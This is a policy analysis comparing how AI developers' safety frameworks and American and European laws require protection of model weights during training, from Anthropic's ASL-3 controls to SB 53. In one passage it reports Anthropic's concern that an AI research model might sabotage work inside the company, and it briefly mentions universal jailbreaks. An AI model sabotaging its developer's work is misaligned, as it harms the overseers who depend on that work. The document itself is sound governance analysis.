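Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After its launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed it. The company wanted to have the measures ready before they became compulsory and to have time to find their faults.

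Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests for weapons-related abilities, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, which was enough under its policy to apply ASL-3 protections. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing was reassuring. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the next version of Opus was also under ASL-3 as a precaution.

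The new security consisted of more than 100 controls. Employees who need access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company devices run only programs on an approved list. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic described most of these controls as established good practice at other security-conscious companies.

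It considered its limits on outbound bandwidth more unusual. They restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and so turn the size of the weights into a defence. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 13 minutes, while at 10 megabits per second the copy would take more than nine days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. If the thief first shrank the file to a quarter of its size by rounding the weights, the slow copy would still take over two days. (These speeds are invented.)

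Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary. It expected to tighten them until even an intruder with deep access would struggle to copy all the weights before someone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Bandwidth limits work as well for a checkpoint as for a finished model, so they suit a rule that applies during training.

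### What protected the weights before the launch

Until that day, Anthropic had deployed all its models under ASL-2, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The ASL-2 Security Standard should stop most opportunistic attackers, which puts it near RAND's SL2. Anthropic listed measures such as dividing its systems into segments, allowing copies of the weights only on approved systems, training staff in security and running a programme against insider threats.

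Anthropic probably trained Opus 4 under security somewhere between the two standards. In October 2024 it published the controls it planned for ASL-3, including approval by several people for access to the weights and fake weights to expose intruders, and said that many of the planned controls were already in place. It is hard to say how close the security was to ASL-3, because neither of Anthropic's accounts of the activation gives dates for individual controls.

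They also do not give the date on which Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The policy required ASL-3 security from that date, not from the launch. If Anthropic reached that conclusion in April, the full standard, or an equally strong interim measure, should have been working in April. Anthropic wrote that it was activating the standard "as part of launching Claude Opus 4", and mentioned neither an interim measure nor a pause in training.

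The first use of Anthropic's training-time rule looked to outsiders much like a rule triggered by release. The company had been preparing since at least the previous autumn and may well have had most of the controls working while Opus 4 was still in training, but outsiders had no way to check whether it met its own deadline.

### The exclusion of insiders

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it was about to apply. Since October 2024, the standard had required protection against employees who might steal the weights, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them.

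The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic, and only they remain in scope.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It explained that neither of the abilities that require ASL-3 security made theft by such employees a large part of the risk:

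- For weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much.
- For automated AI research, the main danger was that the model itself might sabotage work inside the company, which generally does not depend on anyone stealing it.

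Outside critics replied that the exclusion probably covers a large share of the technical staff. They also argued that it weakens protection against outsiders, because hackers commonly break in through an employee's device or account. If a developer can't stop its researchers from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal gang that has hacked one of them, and criminal gangs are still in scope.

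This is a good objection, but the two-person rule partly answers it. A hacker who controls one researcher's account still needs a colleague to approve the request. The rule helps less once a colleague has approved access, or if the hacker can make the request look routine. The change also leaves ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3, which covers attacks by an employee with few resources but real access.

Anthropic's reasoning about weapons is plausible if a thief would keep the model private. It is weaker if the thief sells or publishes the weights, since many people would then have an unguarded model. The reasoning about AI research is harder to accept. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a rival developer or a state, and a less careful owner could use it to build something more dangerous. ASL-3 security might also have to protect much stronger models, because version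 2.2 definitely requires ASL-4 security only once a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had failed to meet its old standard and changed the rule to fit. If Anthropic had concluded by 14 May that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and its security did not meet the wording then in force, it was in breach for a time unless it had interim measures. But there are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or a late review may have revealed a weakness that Anthropic then contained. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and promised at the launch to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but it set no deadline for this, and the standard no longer required it.

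## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers require before release

Anthropic tied its pause rule to a security standard that specified which attackers it had to stop. Other leading developers also promise to protect the weights of dangerous models, but they are less specific about how strong the protection must be and when it must start. OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply their security rules to models still in development. However, they firmly commit to testing for dangerous abilities only before release, so a rule meant for training may not take effect until training is over.

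### OpenAI's rule for High models

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, both with and without safeguards. If a model rated high or critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to tailor its security to that rating to prevent theft of the weights. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower with safeguards.

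The word "tailored" is vague, because OpenAI named neither an attacker to defend against nor a standard to meet. But OpenAI was right to base security on the model's rating without safeguards, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the two lower ratings and keeps two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

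OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before deployment. It also requires that High models have "appropriate security controls as they are developed", so on this wording the security requirement applies during training. Critical models need safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

Other passages in the same document are less clear. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for High models and mentions development only for Critical ones when it explains how it judges sufficiency. It also introduces its security controls as a response to risks "associated with the deployment" of High models. The stricter reading still seems better, because OpenAI's table of thresholds requires protection against misuse before or for external deployment but sets no such condition on the security controls.

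The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI promises to test every covered model before deployment, but it will test a checkpoint during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, followed this policy and forecast no such risk, it would not have to run the test that gave the alarming result on 24 May. The first compulsory test might come in October, shortly before the release on 1 November, and the developer would learn only then that Heron had needed High security since May. If Heron was an agent and a substantial advance on earlier systems, the developer would have to test it before staff began using it on 15 July, which would still be more than seven weeks late.

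OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision, but it doesn't commit to finishing them by any particular date.

### A High model that never leaves the company

For security, OpenAI's appendix is fairly firm: "We will require the following practices for High capability models". The practices include:

- models of how outsiders and insiders might attack, which staff review regularly
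- several layers of defence, including physical security, separated networks and encryption
- access only for people who need it for their jobs, with multi-factor authentication and logging
- approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and checks on suppliers
- round-the-clock monitoring, and exercises in which testers play the attacker
- regular audits by outside firms, with public summaries of the main findings.

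All of this applies to a High model even if only OpenAI's staff use it. Safeguards against malicious users are not required until external deployment. A model rated High for cyberattack capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

If a model is High only in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's table requires no safeguards other than security controls. A model reaches this threshold when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A company might well keep such a model to itself, so the strength of the controls matters a great deal.

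OpenAI's appendix sets no minimum strength for security controls. It refers to general corporate information security standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but not to RAND's levels, and it does not specify which attackers the controls must stop. Companies at SL2 and SL4 could both claim to follow every practice listed. Even for access to High models, OpenAI writes only that it "may require additional approvals", whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 controls already include approval by a second person. OpenAI also calls the safeguards in the appendix illustrative, which is hard to reconcile with "we will require".

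### When OpenAI would halt development

OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models by April 2025. Its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet such a standard. Writing the standard should not be enough to end the halt, because OpenAI's general rule also requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risks during development. The halt rule alone, read literally, could allow development to resume once the standard was written.

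The extra protection also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. This provides a safety buffer, but OpenAI gives no figure for how close to the threshold a model must be. If High security isn't ready for a High model, OpenAI must not deploy the model, but it makes no equivalent promise to halt training.

The company's leadership makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy can decide without it. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

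OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It lists protections specifically for unreleased weights: encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as approval by several people. The framework does not tie these protections to a risk tier or a date, so they seem to apply to any unreleased model, including one still in training.

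This fills part of the gap in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI continues to use. But OpenAI again does not specify which attackers the controls must stop. The company promises not to deploy a model if its remaining risk is too high, but does not say whether it would stop training.

### Google DeepMind's retreat from an automatic hold

Google DeepMind initially had a stricter rule on timing than OpenAI. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model triggered the early-warning tests before its protections were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate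 security.

Google DeepMind's tests left less time before the threshold than Anthropic's. Both companies wanted a warning before a model came within a factor of six of the threshold in effective compute. In the worst case, staff would test just too early to get that warning. Google DeepMind's next test would then come after a sixfold rise, just below the threshold, while Anthropic's would come at two-thirds of it. If a run added compute at a steady rate and reached the threshold on day 60, Anthropic's staff would get their warning by day 40, while Google DeepMind's might get it on day 59.

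Version 1.0 also didn't yet specify which of Google DeepMind's own five security levels each dangerous ability required. The levels ranged from ordinary corporate controls to a system in which hardly any human can access the weights.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, used RAND's scale of security levels but weakened the rule on timing. It dropped the fixed testing intervals. It also stated that a response plan "may involve" putting development on hold, whereas the company had earlier written that it "would" do this or take other steps.

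Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) omits the earlier sentence about a hold. Google DeepMind now lists conditions under which it considers a dangerous model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment", one of which concerns the security of the weights. This implies that development should stop if the company judges security inadequate, but Google DeepMind no longer says so directly.

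Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps this approach and recommends the following security:

- **Weapons.** If a model helps people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, adding to expected harm on a severe scale, it needs level 2+.
- **Cyberattacks.** A model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm needs level 2+.
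- **Manipulation.** A model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add severe harm, needs level 2+. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory.
- **Faster AI research.** A model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past needs level 3.
- **Automated AI research.** A model that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost, needs level 4.

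Level 2+, which Google DeepMind introduced in this version, builds on RAND's SL2 by adding defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and tests by people imitating advanced hackers. The first three thresholds were previously set at level 2. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on insiders in May 2025, when it removed staff with access to the weights from the threats ASL-3 covers.

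Google DeepMind does not require stronger security for models that could help with weapons because it thinks the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. Like Anthropic in its reasoning on insiders, it overlooks thieves who sell or publish the weights. For models that could help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind concedes that well-resourced states might want them, but it thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much and is counting on better automated defences to keep up with attackers and limit the damage.

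Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks, so a "level 3" model at Google need not be protected by every measure on RAND's SL3 list.

### Alert thresholds, and what the early warning requires

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually centres on the recommended protections. Stronger security isn't automatic, and if staff decide the model is still far from dangerous, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

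Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to the company. It firmly requires a full assessment only before a new model's first external deployment. For later versions of the model, staff check after a round of post-training whether its abilities have changed materially. An earlier version of the company's framework, 3.0, also mentioned the end of pretraining as a possible time to test.

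Google might therefore never have to fully assess a model that it keeps for its own researchers. This is awkward because the two thresholds with the highest recommended security both concern AI research, which a company can do in-house. Google partly makes up for this by using evidence of its own research progress, which it can see without releasing anything, to judge whether a model has reached those thresholds.

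### Does Google DeepMind's advice bind Google?

Google DeepMind describes its security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and believes they will work only if every leading developer adopts them. In version 2.0 of its framework, it warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It later removed that warning, but the framework still allows it to apply less security than it recommends.

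Under version 3.1, a dangerous model may remain in development if its weights have the recommended security or if Google judges their security adequate. For example, security can be adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It can therefore depart from the recommended security levels during training as well as at release.

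It makes sense to consider what is already public, as RAND also advised.

Matching a rival's *security* is different, because poorly protected weights are not yet public. Suppose a rival's model and Heron are equally dangerous, and each has the invented 2% monthly chance of theft used earlier. Over five months, the chance that someone steals the rival's model is 9.6%. If Heron's developer settles for the same security, and the thefts are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one model rises to 18.3%, nearly double, even though each developer can justify its security by pointing to the other's.

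OpenAI's exception for rivals is narrower than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. But it must rigorously confirm this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind only has to match the rival, and its exception doesn't require it to tell anyone.

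### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers, including all four companies, and lists weight security among the elements they share. The 2024 edition also had a heading for the conditions under which developers would halt development and deployment. The four companies' 2025 policies differ most on these conditions.

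Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 uses a model's risk rating to decide who can access it and whether development continues. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta rates it high, does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and protects it against hacking and theft. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta rates it critical, stops development, and limits access to a small number of experts. However, Meta promises security for critical models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, a qualification it does not apply to models rated high.

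Microsoft committed in its framework that month to look for early signs of dangerous abilities during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. High-risk models need protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it pauses both development and deployment. This comes nearer to a full training-time rule than OpenAI's treatment of High models, because it combines tests during training, security against named types of attacker and a commitment to pause development.

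Amazon's policy, also from February 2025, requires security measures once a model reaches a critical capability threshold. If those measures are not good enough, Amazon won't deploy the model. Like OpenAI with High models, it does not promise to stop training.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It claimed to have security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, and did not make this wait for a dangerous test result or a release. Such a standard avoids the problem of noticing when a model crosses a threshold. The drawback is that protection doesn't have to increase when a model becomes dangerous enough to interest a state.

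### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, posted a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy sorts the company's unreleased models into three tiers. Liu (2026) explains how the tiers work in a longer Chinese-language article, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

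DeepSeek compares a new model with other companies' models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It rates the model L1 if it is weaker than the best model with published weights, L2 if it equals or beats that model but is weaker than the best models available only through controlled services, and L3 if it equals or beats those models as well. DeepSeek may publish L2 or L3 weights only if an internal ethics committee approves. For L3 weights, the remaining risk must also be below the company's red line by a documented margin.

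The tests assume the model runs without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its own servers, because downloaded weights don't include them. The same tests would suit a rule requiring developers to protect weights from theft, since a thief wouldn't get the filters either.

According to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can respond to unacceptable risk by pausing the release, choosing another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. Although DeepSeek describes the policy as covering a model's whole life, the measures in these news accounts all concern what it may publish, and none protects unreleased weights from theft.

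DeepSeek has no reported duty to guard unreleased weights. This hardly matters for a model it is about to publish, because a thief would gain only a few weeks. It does matter for an L3 model that fails the review, because the weights DeepSeek then holds back as unsafe to publish would be its most dangerous.

### The policies compared

The table gives the versions discussed above. "Vague" marks wording that leaves the company to decide what the rule demands.

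| Developer | Trigger | Moment when security is due | Required level | If security is not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model significantly increases an existing danger | During development, though some passages refer only to deployment | Listed practices, no named attacker (vague) | No deployment; no promise to stop training |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model creates a new kind of danger, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | During development, whatever the release plans | Not yet written in April 2025 | Development halts |
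| Google DeepMind, misuse | Model reaches a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Before further development or deployment, once an assessment finds the level | 2+, or whatever the company judges adequate (vague) | Risk is unacceptable for further development; no explicit halt |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Model greatly speeds up or automates AI research | The same | 3 or 4, with the same exceptions (vague) | The same |
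| Meta | High or critical risk rating | When Meta assigns the rating | Restricted access and protection from theft; at critical, only as far as practicable (vague) | High: no release. Critical: development stops. Both follow from the rating, however good the security |
| Microsoft | High or critical risk rating | When an assessment finds the risk, including during pretraining | For high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | Development and deployment pause |
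| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | When the model reaches the threshold | Measures suited to the risk (vague) | No deployment |
| xAI | None; a general standard | At all times | Protection against motivated non-state attackers | No pause in training tied to the standard |
| DeepSeek | Tier L2 or L3 | Before it publishes the weights | None reported for unreleased weights | No publication if the risk is unacceptable |

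After the test on 24 May, Heron would face different requirements under each policy. Microsoft's policy would require protection against most criminals and insiders, and a pause if the company could not reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind's policy would recommend level 2+, one step below the SL3 protection in the original example, and might accept weaker security if rivals' security was weaker. On the stricter reading, OpenAI's policy would require its listed practices immediately, but training could continue without them.

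## Draft and enacted laws, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both rewritten their own policies. A law is harder to change, and it also applies to companies that would never have volunteered. Between 2023 and 2026, American and European lawmakers wrote several rules that affect the weights of unfinished models. California's SB 1047 came closest to a full training-time rule. It would have required developers to have working security before starting a large training run, but the governor vetoed it. The American state laws that followed mainly require developers to describe their security, and let them decide how strong it should be.

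### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security. Each company had to report:

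- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the weights, and how it protected them
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would take just under 12 days to reach 10^26 operations.

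The order covered training explicitly, but it required only disclosure. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could have complied by reporting in February that its security was poor. The reporting clause would not have allowed officials to delay the training run on 1 March.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

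### SB 1047: security before the first training step

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The final text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

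A model had to meet both conditions, so the compute threshold could only narrow the bill's scope, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*. The same is true of the cost threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of just over 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the model is covered. If the rental price halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the model is not covered. Heron's training run, which is three times as large, would cost about $417 million at the first price and $208 million at the second, so Heron is covered either way.

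A state agency would have updated the bill's compute thresholds every year from 2027. But it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, which would only have risen with inflation, so it could not have extended the law to cheaper models, even dangerous ones.

The bill required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place "before beginning to initially train a covered model". These had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several kinds of attack, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. This definition fits the state-backed groups in RAND's SL4 better than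 an ordinary criminal gang.

The developer also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. It had to write a safety and security protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities, and publish a redacted version.

Heron's developer would have needed all this on 1 March. It would have had to rely on its planned number of operations, because the actual number can't be counted before a run starts. A developer that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and later extended it past the threshold would have crossed it after its security deadline.

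Earlier drafts of SB 1047 relied more on forecasts of danger. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page for one such draft, developers had to take precautions before training a model they had assessed as risky. The final text removed that condition and required security for every covered model.

**In-house models.** Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, complained in July that the draft restricted commercial and public use of dangerous models but was unclear about companies that kept models in-house. The final text resolved this by requiring a developer to assess a model and add safeguards before using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Heron's developer would have had to do this before staff began using the model on 15 July, instead of before its release on 1 November.

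**The standard of care.** Neither "reasonable" nor "appropriate" corresponds to a security level. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

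The comparison with rivals has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's exception for matching other companies' security, because a whole industry can be careless. But the bill made none of these factors conclusive, and developers also had to consider guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government.

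From 2026, developers would have needed an annual independent audit. They would also have had to report a theft of weights to the state's attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For Heron, those fines would have been about $42 million and $125 million, with compute priced at $2 an hour. Fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm, including theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Even without harm, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply.

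### Objections to SB 1047, and the veto

Opponents argued that the bill would burden start-ups and slow research. Supporters replied that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and noted on the campaign page that many leading developers already took many of the same precautions. This is a good answer for start-ups, which rarely spend that much on one model, but a weaker one for large developers. RAND thought that defences against the most capable states might take five years to build, so a court that read the words about advanced persistent threats literally could have demanded security that no company had. The word "reasonable" would probably have prevented this, but developers could not be sure.

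Companies that publish their weights objected for a different reason. They feared liability for what other people do with a published model, which they cannot control. Wiener's side replied that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, and that a developer could still publish a model if its tests found no highly hazardous abilities. This only partly answered the complaint, because the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause catastrophic harm. The complaint has little to do with theft, though, because a developer that planned to publish its weights only had to guard them until then.

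Others objected that the evidence of danger was too weak. In an analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might make prevention impossible if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. For weight security, waiting is the more serious risk, because a developer can relax its security later but cannot recover stolen weights.

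Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but gave these reasons for rejecting SB 1047:

- By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model.
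- Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing, and keep pace with the technology.

Newsom was right that the bill missed small models, and the $100 million threshold made this hard to fix. That is a better argument for adding triggers, as Executive Order 14110 did for biological models, than for leaving the largest models unregulated. His argument about settings is reasonable for rules on how companies use AI, but it does not work for theft, because a thief does not have to use the model as its developer did. Even if customers only use a model to summarise invoices, its stolen weights could still help someone build a weapon.

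### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control model weights through export law. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly restricted the sale of advanced chips abroad, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. The bureau's stated concerns included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

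The control applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the count included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing data. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says that models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published ones. Both exemptions fit RAND's point that the right level of security depends on what is already public.

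Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most of the world without a licence if they stored them securely. The conditions, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), were far more detailed than SB 1047's. A data centre holding the weights had to:

- meet the federal government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, with extra controls and a yearly check by an accredited assessor
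- keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used
- vet people with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats
- limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights.

The last condition works like Anthropic's bandwidth limits. If the permitted transfer rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could access the model only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface, such as one for running or fine-tuning it. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 64 kilobytes a second. If a thief could compress the file to a quarter of its size, the threshold would fall to about 16 kilobytes a second.

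The control could apply before a model's release. Heron's checkpoints would have come under it from 31 March, when the run reached 10^26 operations, if they were more capable than the best published model. But the rule governed the movement of weights across borders, so a developer that trained Heron in the United States and kept every copy there would have had no security duty under it. The rule also exempted deliberate publication, so a company could legally publish weights that it could not legally store on a poorly secured server abroad.

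Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. Two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce any of it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, titled *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also abolished the export classification for model weights.

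### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Heron would pass 10^25 operations on its third day of training. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would, which might mean before training began.

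The Act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the code, each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects based on its models' current and likely future capabilities. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version doesn't mention a level, but the attackers it requires developers to include are similar to those at SL3. The code covers insiders without the exception Anthropic made for employees with access to the weights.

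Protection applies across the model's whole life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Commission's guidelines treat that life as beginning with the large pretraining run. The code lists measures specifically for unreleased weights:

- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption in storage and in transit
- tightly restricted interfaces
- screening of people with access
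- outside reviews of security.

A developer may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. It may also introduce protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

The code is the closest thing to a training-time security rule now in force. For Heron, some protection would be due on 1 March and more as the model improved. Because protections are phased in, developers don't have to guard early checkpoints heavily, but the strongest protections may arrive too late if the model becomes dangerous sooner than expected. The code also exempts any model less capable than at least one model with published weights.

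A second weakness is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. A developer that never offered Heron in Europe could argue that neither the Act nor a code for complying with it applied. The Act's preamble also suggests that some purely internal uses fall outside its rules on general-purpose models.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

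### California and New York settle on disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 is unusually explicit about unreleased weights. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its cybersecurity practices for protecting these weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Half-trained checkpoints are unreleased weights, so the framework has to cover training.

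California's SB 53 does not set a minimum for these security practices. A developer must follow the framework it publishes or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it can comply by promising little and doing what it promised. The risk of fines may also lead companies to make vaguer promises. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary policy binding, including one that triggers security requirements during training, but it does not require companies to have such a trigger.

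SB 53 also has a weaker requirement for reporting theft than SB 1047 would have had. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while SB 1047 would have required a report once the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. If a thief copied Heron in June, the developer might not have to report it under SB 53 until someone was hurt or killed.

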